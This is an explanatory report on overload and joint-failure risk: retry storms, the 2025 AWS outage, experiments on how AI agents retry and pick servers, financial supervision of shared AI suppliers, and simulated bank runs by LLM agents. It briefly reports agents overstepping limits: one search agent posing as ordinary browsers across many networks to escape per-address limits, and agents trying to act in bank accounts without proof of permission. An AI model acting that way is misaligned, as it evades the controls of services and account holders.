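A metastable failure is an overload that persists after its original cause is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the trigger, such as a faulty update, from the sustaining effect, such as retries, that keeps the system overloaded. Repairing the trigger does not end the failure, so engineers also have to stop the sustaining effect, usually by reducing the load.

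Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load at which a system always recovers by itself once the trigger has gone. In the simplest case it is

safe load = capacity / w,

where w is the largest factor by which the sustaining effect can multiply the work. (If overload also slows the machines down, the safe load is lower still.) With up to three attempts, the service in the example has a safe load of 1,000 / 3, or about 333 requests a second. At 300, even the full number of retries would come to only 900, which the service could handle. At its normal 600, it works well every day but might not recover from a bad minute.

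Operators often accept this risk because spare capacity is expensive. In the paper's example, a database can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) deals with 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database gets ten times the load it can handle.

The study found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They accounted for at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, over the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load.

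The researchers searched more than 600 public incident reports, according to Huang's (2022) slides. The reports often give few details, so the researchers sometimes had to judge what had sustained a failure, and the study cannot show how common such failures are. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a paper by AWS employees, describes these failures as rare and says that ordinary protections prevent or limit the vast majority of cloud failures.

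### Protections against overload

A program can wait longer before each retry, for example about one second before the first, two before the second and four before the third, with each wait partly random. The randomness spreads retries out, like the randomised delay on car chargers. But longer waits only postpone retries. If new customers keep arriving during a long outage, their first attempts alone may overload the service.

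**Retry budgets.** Many programs limit the number of attempts for each request, but this still allows a storm when many requests fail together, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. A retry budget instead limits retries to a share of all traffic. If retries may add at most 10%, they are available for occasional failures but run out quickly in a large one. The difference is greatest when several layers retry:

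| Rule for retries | Largest load from 600 requests a second | Safe load with a capacity of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 600 | 1,000 |
| One layer, three attempts | 1,800 | 333 |
| Three layers, three attempts each | 16,200 | 37 |
| One layer, 10% budget | 660 | 909 |
| Three layers, 10% budget each | 799 | 751 |

With **load shedding**, an overloaded service rejects some requests immediately so that it can answer the rest in time. In the earlier example, the service could complete up to 1,000 useful requests a second while only 600 new ones arrived, so the backlog would clear. Rejecting a request must take much less work than answering it, and someone has to decide which requests matter most.

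Load shedding lets a service protect itself from its callers, while a **software circuit breaker** makes the caller hold back when its requests fail. For example, a program might stop calling a service for 30 seconds after half of its last 100 requests have failed, then send one trial request and resume only if that succeeds. Unlike a trading halt, this stops only one program's calls to one service.

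Software circuit breakers can also make a partial failure worse. If one of ten database machines breaks and 10% of requests fail, a breaker that trips at 10% cuts the program off from the nine machines that still work. Programs with the same settings may also all resume sending requests at once, so the length of each pause should vary randomly.

Load shedding has the strongest direct evidence because engineers have used it to end many real outages. The evidence for budgets and software circuit breakers comes more from calculation and engineers' experience.

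### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted services for more than 14 hours. It took the messaging app Signal offline for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025). *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) is AWS's own account, but it is detailed, and AWS admits several weaknesses.

The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. One automated system, the Planner, regularly produced new lists of addresses. Three others, called Enactors, put the lists into effect. The Enactors worked independently so that if one failed, the others could continue.

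Each Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but only once, before it started. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it worked, a second Enactor put a much newer list in place and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one, because its earlier check was out of date. The second Enactor then deleted that list because it was old. This left DynamoDB with no addresses and the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

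| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses, and the system that manages physical servers begins to recover |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting parts of that system |
| 5:28 a.m. | The system has recovered, but a backlog of network settings remains |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off an automatic response that was removing working equipment |
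| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed again |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual servers normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Once the addresses were back, the overload began in the system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting computers. The manager holds a temporary lease on each server and renews it every few minutes. Renewals needed DynamoDB, so leases had gradually expired during the outage. At 2:25 a.m. the manager tried to renew them across the whole region. There were so many that the renewals timed out before finishing and went back in the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

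Suppose a manager can process 1,000 renewals a minute and each must finish within five minutes. If it works on 20,000 at once, each takes 20 minutes, so they all time out. If it works on 5,000 at a time, it finishes all 20,000 in 20 minutes. Limiting how many renewals it handles at once can therefore make recovery much faster.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several other steps before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied the queues. The manager had made no progress for nearly two hours, but it recovered within 75 minutes of the change. Because AWS introduced the limits and restarts together, the account does not show how much each contributed.

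Another automatic protection then caused trouble. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, check whether each machine works and stop using any that fails. New servers failed these checks because their network settings had not arrived. Machines went out of service, passed the next check and came back, and this switching overloaded the checking system. An automatic response then removed more working capacity, until engineers turned that response off.

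About four-fifths of the disruption came after programs could reach DynamoDB again. Some of this was ordinary work on a backlog, so not all of it was metastable. AWS later promised to test recovery from this kind of overload, to slow incoming work when queues grow, and to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. Like a firm's order limit, the cap restricts the harm from a mistaken automatic decision without having to detect the mistake.

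The systems in this outage followed fixed rules, but the lesson about recovery applies almost unchanged to AI agents. The overload depended on how much work had piled up and how soon it expired. If thousands of agents waited for a payment service to come back, their combined demand could overload it again, even if each had behaved sensibly. An agent might diagnose an unfamiliar fault faster than a person, but it couldn't help if it ran on the cloud that had failed. This could easily happen, because many firms depend on the same few cloud suppliers.

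### Why congestion control lasted

Jacobson and Karels put their changes into Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, so its users got congestion control by default. Most people never replace the part of an operating system that sends packets, so a rule that every user had to choose and install would probably have spread much more slowly.

Packet loss also remained a usable signal as networks changed, and a sender can detect it without any agreement with the network's owner. Engineers later added other signals. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes a 1994 method, TCP Vegas, that used rising delay as a warning before any packets were lost. Google's BBR also takes delay into account.

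A sender can cheat, however, by ignoring the signal. If sender A in the example never halved, it would send 92 packets a round after three overloads, and sender B would send 5.5. But a home user who modified an operating system to do this would gain little, perhaps a slightly faster download. Jacobson also expected that network equipment could discard most packets from a sender that took more than its share. The small gain from cheating is probably as important as the rule itself.

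The evidence for congestion control is stronger than the evidence for most measures against joint failure. The mechanism is clear, a test on a shared link showed a large effect, and the method remained in use as the internet grew from thousands of users to billions. However, there was no comparable internet without congestion control to measure it against.

### Whether AI agents slow down when asked

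A server can signal congestion to an agent with an error code and a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI search agents obey this header. The agents were asked questions about web pages on the researchers' own servers. The researchers made the servers return errors and counted the requests that followed.

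| Response from the server | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | 3–8 requests | 1 | 5–7 |
| Permanent error | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Endless redirection | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

No service waited the ten seconds the server specified and then retried. Anthropic's agent did not retry at all, which is safe for the server. OpenAI's retried one type of temporary error too early and did not retry another. xAI's sent several requests at once whether or not anything was wrong, with a median of six per question. Agents therefore lack a shared default like the one that came with Berkeley's Unix.

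Some agents do limit repeated requests, by not requesting a page again for some time after an error. Chen and colleagues repaired a page after an error and asked the agents about it again. OpenAI's agent did not request the page for about 25 minutes, and Anthropic's did not request it at any point in the test, which lasted up to 11 hours. This works like a software circuit breaker that sends no trial requests. It protects the server, but users hear that a page is broken long after someone has fixed it. All three services also reuse stored pages for several users, which further reduces the load.

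These measurements of how the agents' software responds to errors are sound, because the researchers controlled the servers and could see every request. They do not show what happens when a real service is short of capacity, and the agents were only reading pages. An agent that makes purchases may restart a task after its software has already retried, which adds another layer of retries. If it made three attempts at the shopping task in the earlier example, the 27 requests would become 81. It could also pay twice, unless each payment carried a unique number that let the bank recognise a repeat.

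### Whether AI agents spread out

Agents also have to divide scarce capacity among themselves. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and chose between two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs a round and server B could complete two, so a perfect division would have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds.

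In one test, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose server A. The ten whose jobs A rejected then all moved to server B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. The groups finished sooner when they could not see these figures. The figures were accurate, but they made the agents switch servers together, like electric car chargers that all switch to the cheaper period. Internet senders also receive a common signal, but each changes how much it sends instead of moving all its traffic elsewhere.

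In a later test, nine agents had one round left, so the two servers could complete at most eight jobs. The agents learned that a request to server A had recently succeeded. Four of the five models then sent almost every request to A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many to server B and completed 4.9. If each agent had chosen A at random with 74% probability, they would have completed 7.4 on average.

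Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a different random number without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.0 jobs to 7.4, and Gemini's from 4.9 to 7.4. In a follow-up test, both models did much worse when all nine agents received the same number, so the benefit came from the differences between agents. But GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent nearly everything to A, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the time. Giving agents random numbers is therefore unreliable unless their software turns the number into a choice of server. Each group consisted of copies of one model with almost identical instructions, and a mixed group might spread out more.

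Nobody seems to have good field data on how often many agents send requests at once. *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026) found that shopping and web-search agents produce more uneven traffic than conversational AI, but it measured how much data each request carried, not whether different agents' requests coincided. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) invented its scenario of a sudden rush of agents because no measurements from real services were available.

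The incentive to cheat may be the biggest difference from the internet. An agent that competes for a concert ticket, a delivery slot or the last cash in a failing bank can win by sending more requests than its rivals, so an owner whose agent holds back can lose something valuable. Services would have to enforce limits themselves, for example by giving each customer a fixed share and using little computation to reject requests beyond it. To do this, they need to know who is sending the requests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents identified themselves in the tests, but xAI's looked like ordinary browsers and used addresses on more than a thousand networks, so a limit on each address would hardly have affected them.

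Limits on each verified account would work better, and they would apply equally to a simple script and an AI agent. AI companies could also spread better retry rules quickly by building them into the software their agents use. This would probably prevent many accidental overloads, but it would not stop an owner from switching the rules off if they had something to gain.

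## Monitoring markets and shared AI suppliers

To judge whether AI agents could fail together, market supervisors need to know who uses which model, how similarly the models act under stress, and which suppliers many firms share. They have reasonable information about suppliers, some about models, and almost none about behaviour under stress.

### The US record of every order

The CFTC and SEC staffs needed almost five months to explain the 2010 flash crash, partly because they had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a rule to create a single record, the consolidated audit trail, and adopted the rule in 2012. The project ran years late. The exchanges, which had to build it, replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting only in June 2020.

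The audit trail covers US-listed shares and options. It records when a broker received each order, every change or cancellation, each firm or exchange that handled the order, and any trade that resulted. Each record has a timestamp and a code for the customer's account, so an investigator can follow one order from the customer to the trade. The database takes in hundreds of billions of records a day.

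In 2016 the exchanges expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost at most $55 million a year to run. By 2025 the annual budget was about $250 million. Under a 2023 SEC order, brokers would have paid most of this, but Citadel Securities and a trade group sued, and a federal appeals court overturned the order in July 2025. Critics also object to a government database of every investor's trades. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors.

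There is no public evidence that the audit trail has prevented a crash, and it is unlikely to, because brokers have until the next morning to report and a crash is over by then. It has helped explain events afterward. SEC staff used it to show that the number of accounts trading GameStop shares on a single day rose from under 10,000 to nearly 900,000 during January 2021. But they published their report in October, nine months later, so the explanation came no faster than in 2010 despite better data. The audit trail may also deter manipulation, but that would be hard to measure.

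It leaves out futures, although the 2010 crash began in E-Mini futures, and it does not record which AI model produced an order. In the EU, firms' trade reports include a code for the algorithm responsible, but each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms using the same model would report different ones. A common code for the model and its version would let supervisors check, after a market disruption, whether orders from one model had moved together. Firms whose agents combine several models would be harder to classify.

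### Who uses which model

For now, supervisors rely mainly on surveys. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% used Anthropic's and 15% used DeepSeek's. At least 33% must have used both OpenAI's and Google's. This overlap may make finance look more diverse than it is, because a bank that uses one supplier's model to summarise documents and another's to write software may be unable to swap them.

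Dependence on a few suppliers seems to be growing in the UK. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the three largest model suppliers accounted for 44% of reported model providers. In the 2026 survey, the three largest accounted for 54% of relationships with sellers of model access. The comparison is rough because both the question and the group of respondents changed. According to Lewis Silkin, the 2026 survey also found that outside suppliers provided 39% of firms' AI systems but 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material.

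Like counts of firms that use agents, these percentages do not show how much trading or lending depends on each model, and firms may not know this themselves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more other companies adapt it, and a bank or investment firm uses the result. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how it is used, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses. Some risks arise only from the combination of weakness and use. The paper concludes that no company involved has a complete picture and that regulation should cover more of the chain. Microsoft, one of the suppliers in question, funded the research, though this conclusion hardly favours it.

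### How often different models make the same mistakes

Several studies have measured whether AI models from different companies make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

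Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Even after this adjustment, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, today's models share more errors than the ones in either study.

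Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial systems for tasks such as speech recognition in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). More people were misjudged by every system than independent errors would explain, so a customer who switched to a rival after a mistake would often get the same mistake. When one system improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom another system already judged correctly.

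Models that make the same errors on tests won't necessarily make the same trades, because test questions have right answers and a decision to sell in a panic often does not. The server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues is closer to the problem, although it didn't involve money or prices. In it, four of five models, from two companies, sent almost all their requests to the same server.

A supervisor could measure the similarity directly by giving firms' agents the same simulated crises, with their real instructions and limits. Suppose two agents each sell in 20 of 100 crises. If they decide independently, both sell in about four. If both sell in 15, the correlation between their decisions is

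(0.15 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.69.

The two agents make the same decision in 90 of the 100 crises, but independent agents would do so in 68, because both usually hold. The correlation is therefore more useful than the rate of agreement, and it is the value missing from the earlier calculation of how much error a large group of agents shares. Supervisors would have to repeat the test after every model update, and it would not cover a crisis unlike any of the hundred.

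### When a better model makes the group worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* that sharing a model can do harm even without a crisis. They study employers who choose between their own judgement and a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Each employer can gain by adopting the algorithm, but if they all adopt it, they can make worse choices as a group.

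In a small example, two employers, acting in random order, each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. A recruiter ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm 70%. When either is wrong, the good candidate is equally likely to be ranked second or third. The table gives an employer's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
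|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the rival does, so both adopt it and each ends up with 42.5%, compared with 44% if they had used separate recruiters. The loss comes from cases where the algorithm's first choice is wrong. An employer who picks second from the same list then finds the good candidate half the time, while a separate recruiter would do so 70% of the time.

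The result depends on how much better the algorithm is. If it were right more than 76% of the time, both employers would gain from sharing it. The theory therefore gives no general reason to stop firms from using the best model. But it shows that firms will not choose the right amount of diversity by themselves, because each ignores how its independent judgement benefits the others. The same reasoning could apply to banks that assess borrowers, and it applies unchanged to AI agents because it depends only on how accurate and independent the judgements are.

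### CrowdStrike and the case for staged updates

A shared supplier can also stop many firms at once, as CrowdStrike did on 19 July 2024. At 04:09 UTC, it sent an update to its security software on Windows computers. The update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it accessed memory outside the permitted range and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's own analysis found that the program that checked updates was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty update.

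CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing when they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage did disproportionate damage because large organisations used these computers for essential work. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

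CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent this kind of update to everyone at once. It has since promised to stage these too. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected computers first, and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. Security updates often protect against new attacks, so staging them leaves the customers who wait exposed for longer. An hour between stages would probably have been enough to catch this fault, since the computers crashed almost immediately.

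Staged updates would work less well for AI models. They would catch a new version that produced errors or stopped responding. But a version more inclined to sell in a panic would look normal in a calm week, and every firm would have it before the next panic. Suppliers would also have to test new versions in simulated crises. It matters too which customers are updated together. If a supplier updated all the large dealers in one government bond market on the same day, a fault could remove most of that market's buyers even though only a few customers had the new version.

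### International indicators and EU oversight

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, suggests indicators for how widely firms use AI, how much they depend on outside suppliers and how far AI might make markets move together. For suppliers, the main things to measure are how critical the service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch. The FSB found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring, relied heavily on surveys and lacked common definitions.

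Indicators for suppliers are more developed than those for market behaviour because counting contracts is easier than predicting who will sell. The FSB's AI priority for 2026 was sound practices for financial institutions, and it held a consultation that June, according to Breeden (2026) in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Sound practices can make each firm safer, but a supervisor cannot learn from them how many firms rely on the same model.

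The EU has gone further with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for computer services and report it to its regulator each year, as Mondaq's *Asset Management* explains. EU supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. They can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly.

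They published their first list of 19 suppliers in November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) still gave the total as 19 in July 2026. The criteria for designation are due for review in 2027.

EU supervisors can inspect a designated supplier and make recommendations. They can penalise it for withholding information, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the service. This threat is weakest against the most widely used suppliers, because cutting off a cloud company that hundreds of banks depend on could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

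In July 2026 the EU supervisors also issued a statement on the most advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) notes that the statement places no new legal duties on AI companies. The companies instead face pressure through their contracts with banks, which must cover terms such as audits, incident reports and the bank's right to leave. A large bank might get an AI company to accept these terms, but a small one has much less power to insist on them.

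DORA has at least produced better data about failures. Financial firms reported 3,383 major computer incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with a failure at an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption. One year of figures is too little to show whether oversight is reducing the number of incidents. The total also counts one failure reported by a hundred firms the same way as a hundred unrelated failures. To study systemic risk, supervisors would need to group the reports by cause.

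### Which AI companies the UK oversees

The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury designated the first companies only 18 months later. These were the European or UK businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November 2026 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the government expects the number of designated firms to remain small.

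None of the nine is a specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google develops its own models and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's. But the regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic, so designating Google does not necessarily bring its AI models under oversight. The FCA described the first four as cloud and technology providers and did not mention AI models.

Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. The regulators can also make and enforce rules for them. It is much too early to say whether this prevents outages. The AWS failure of October 2025 suggests that the regulators could usefully ask for evidence, for example, that a supplier has rehearsed a restart with every customer trying to reconnect.

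Breeden wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if a failure or disruption of its service would threaten financial stability. This test covers outages, but it fits less well when a service works normally and leads many firms to sell at once. Even if the Treasury designated every large AI company, supervisors would still need another way to deal with such herding.

UK firms must give regulators more detail about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. UK and EU authorities also agreed in January 2026 to share information about the suppliers they both oversee. A supplier register could still fail to show that two banks use the same model if one buys it directly and the other gets it inside a software package, so firms would need to name the underlying model as well as the seller.

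### The dispute over waiting and seeing

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the "wait-and-see approach". It wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

Breeden rejected the description in a letter of 1 April. She listed the Bank's principles for managing models, its surveys, its meetings with firms and a public-private group that studies dependence on AI suppliers. She said the Bank was analysing a range of AI scenarios to inform its wider stress testing, and was working with authorities abroad on simulations of herding. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, had concluded that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but warned that the risk could grow quickly.

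The Committee published the replies on 16 April and directed its sharpest criticism at the Treasury. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", Bruce reported for Reuters. A Treasury minister told the Committee to expect the first designations that year but would not name the companies.

The Committee had the better case on suppliers, and the Bank had the better case on trading. In the 2024 survey, three companies already accounted for 73% of firms' cloud relationships, so the Treasury did not need to wait for AI agents before designating them. Few firms let agents trade, so a detailed trading rule would have covered little. But most of what Breeden listed was research and discussion, which prepares for action without reducing the risk. Eighteen months also passed before the first designations, and a regime that slow would act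 too late if firms handed trading to agents within a year.

The Treasury has since met the Committee's deadline for cloud suppliers but not for AI companies. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the Committee welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to add specific AI firms later. In October the head of the FCA told the Committee that it was not asking for new powers over AI, according to The Legal 500.

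### Backup models and diversity requirements

Regulators could require firms to keep a backup model from a second supplier in case of an outage. They could also try to reduce herding by limiting how many firms rely on any one model.

Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several clouds so that payments can continue if one fails (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*). This works because the same program gives the same results on any cloud. AI models are harder to swap because a firm has to write and test separate instructions for each one, and test again whenever a supplier changes its model. If two suppliers each release four versions a year, the firm needs eight rounds of testing instead of four. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the cost, but testing would probably cost more than access to a backup model that is rarely used.

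The benefit of a backup supplier depends on whether the two suppliers fail separately. Suppose each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 30 seconds a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud they share, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. The backup still removes 90% of the downtime, which makes it worthwhile for a service such as payments, but a regulator who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining downtime by a factor of about 100.

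Firms may also all switch suppliers at the same moment. If the largest supplier handles half of all requests and fails, the others suddenly face twice their normal load. Without spare capacity they could fail too, as online services can when all their callers retry at once. Backup contracts would need to reserve capacity, which costs money even when nobody uses it. The 2026 survey found that most firms have not tested whether they could leave an important cloud supplier. An expert panel at the Bank of England expects firms to adopt AI faster than AI suppliers become replaceable, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England*, a summary of a German newspaper report.

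Limits on sharing a model have a less obvious problem. In the earlier example, 50 firms each sell $40 million in one ten-minute period out of ten, and buyers can take $600 million. Suppose firms with the same model always act together and firms with different models act independently.

| Number of models | Firms using each | Periods in which sales exceed $600 million | Periods in which all 50 firms sell |
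|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 25 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 8% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.3% | Almost none |
| 50 | 1 | 0.002% | Almost none |

Moving from one model to two makes the worst case ten times rarer, but it nearly doubles how often the market is overwhelmed, because 25 firms are enough to overwhelm it. The total risk begins to fall only with about five models, and large reductions require even more. Since a few companies supply most of the models in finance, a rule that only required a second brand might do little to reduce herding.

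The table's figures also depend on the models being independent, and models from different brands may not be. AI companies train on much of the same public text, and some train their models partly on the output of others. Two agents from different companies may also read the same news service and price feed. A limit based on brand names would count such agents as diverse even if they always sold at the same time. Diversity also means more errors on ordinary days. If half the firms had to move from a model that misjudges 10% of loans to one that misjudges 12%, the average error rate would rise to 11%, in return for protection on rare bad days.

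A backup requirement is therefore easier to justify than limits on sharing suppliers, at least for services that must run without interruption. Limits would make more sense once supervisors could measure how similarly agents behave, because the limits could then apply to groups of agents that act alike, regardless of brand.

A bank's most independent backup may be the fixed-rule program that its AI agent replaced. That program would do the job less well, but it would not share the agent's errors or supplier. The bank would have to maintain and test it regularly, since Knight Capital's losses began with old code that nobody had checked for years.

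## Experiments with AI agents in bank runs and markets

Several research groups have put AI agents into simulated crises to see how they behave under stress. Bank runs are an obvious place to start because economists have studied them for decades, and a run can bring down a bank without anyone making a mistake.

### Why a sound bank can fail

A bank lets depositors withdraw their money at any time but puts most of it into loans and bonds that are repaid over years. If many depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell these assets quickly at low prices, which leaves less for those who stay. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has a good reason to go first. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this argument in 1983. In their model, depositors' expectations are self-fulfilling, so everyone may stay and be better off, or everyone may withdraw and ruin the bank.

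Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) used a simulated bank for their experiments in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. It has 15 depositors with 15 units of money in total. The bank holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. Each unit of assets pays 1.131 at the end of the game but only 0.85 if the bank sells it early. A depositor gets 1 per unit by leaving early and 1.114 by staying to the end.

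If nobody leaves, the bank ends up with 1.125 + 1.131 × 15.075 = 18.17 and owes 1.114 × 15 = 16.71, so it has a surplus of 1.46. The first withdrawals do no harm because the bank pays them in cash. After that, it must sell about 1.18 units of assets to pay out one unit, and those assets would have been worth 1.33 at the end. The withdrawal also cancels a debt of 1.114, so the net cost to the bank is about 0.22. Once the cash has gone, the bank can still cover its debts after W units of withdrawals if

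1.131 × (15.075 − (W − 1.125) / 0.85) ≥ 1.114 × (15 − W).

This gives W ≤ 8.48. If every depositor has one unit, the bank survives eight withdrawals and fails at the ninth. The remaining assets then sell for about 4.94, so the six depositors who stayed get 0.82 each.

A depositor who could decide only once would therefore compare a sure payoff of 1 from withdrawing with a payoff from staying of 1.114 if the bank survives or 0.82 if it fails. Staying is better only if the bank has at least a 61% chance of surviving. A depositor who is sure that the bank's assets are good might still withdraw because they doubt that the other depositors will stay.

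### Barr's warning about runs within minutes

Michael Barr spoke in Milan on 16 November 2026 about how fast such a run could happen. Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr argued that an AI agent could spot a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign of instability at the bank, and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before the bank could manage its cash or regulators could step in.

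For comparison, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023. If they had done so within ten minutes, the bank would have needed more than $4 billion a minute.

Barr's two triggers work differently. Agents that react to signs of trouble could cause a classic run. Agents that only seek higher interest rates could drain a bank that nobody distrusts, since many banks rely on customers who rarely move their savings. That outflow could also cause a run if agents that watch for trouble take it as a bad sign.

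Barr's warning is a forecast. He said that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof of permission, but he named no banks and gave no number of incidents. He was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve. Whether agents would run on a bank depends on how they behave when others might withdraw, which researchers can at least simulate.

### Seven models in three simulated crises

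Fu and colleagues call their set of experiments FRAIL. It has three settings:

- In the bank run, each of the 15 depositors decides in up to 12 rounds whether to stay or withdraw.
- In debt rollover, eight lenders have lent to one borrower, and their loans fall due in four waves. A lender whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend the loan for one more round. The borrower has little cash until its first assets pay out in round 4.
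- In crowdfunding, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project, which needs 14 units by the end of round 9. If it falls short, the backers get their money back.

The researchers tested seven models in September 2026, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax. In each episode, copies of a single model played every part. Each model played five episodes of each setting under each set of rules, for a total of 420 episodes.

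Under the basic rules, agents could not communicate or see one another's individual actions. They saw only the overall finances at the end of the previous round. No agent was instructed to cause trouble. Even so, 77% of the bank-run episodes and 83% of the debt-rollover episodes ended in failure, although both the bank and the borrower would have survived if everyone had stayed. Only 23% of the crowdfunding episodes failed.

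The difference makes sense because a depositor who leaves weakens the bank for everyone else, while a backer who hesitates does not damage the project and can still pledge in the next round.

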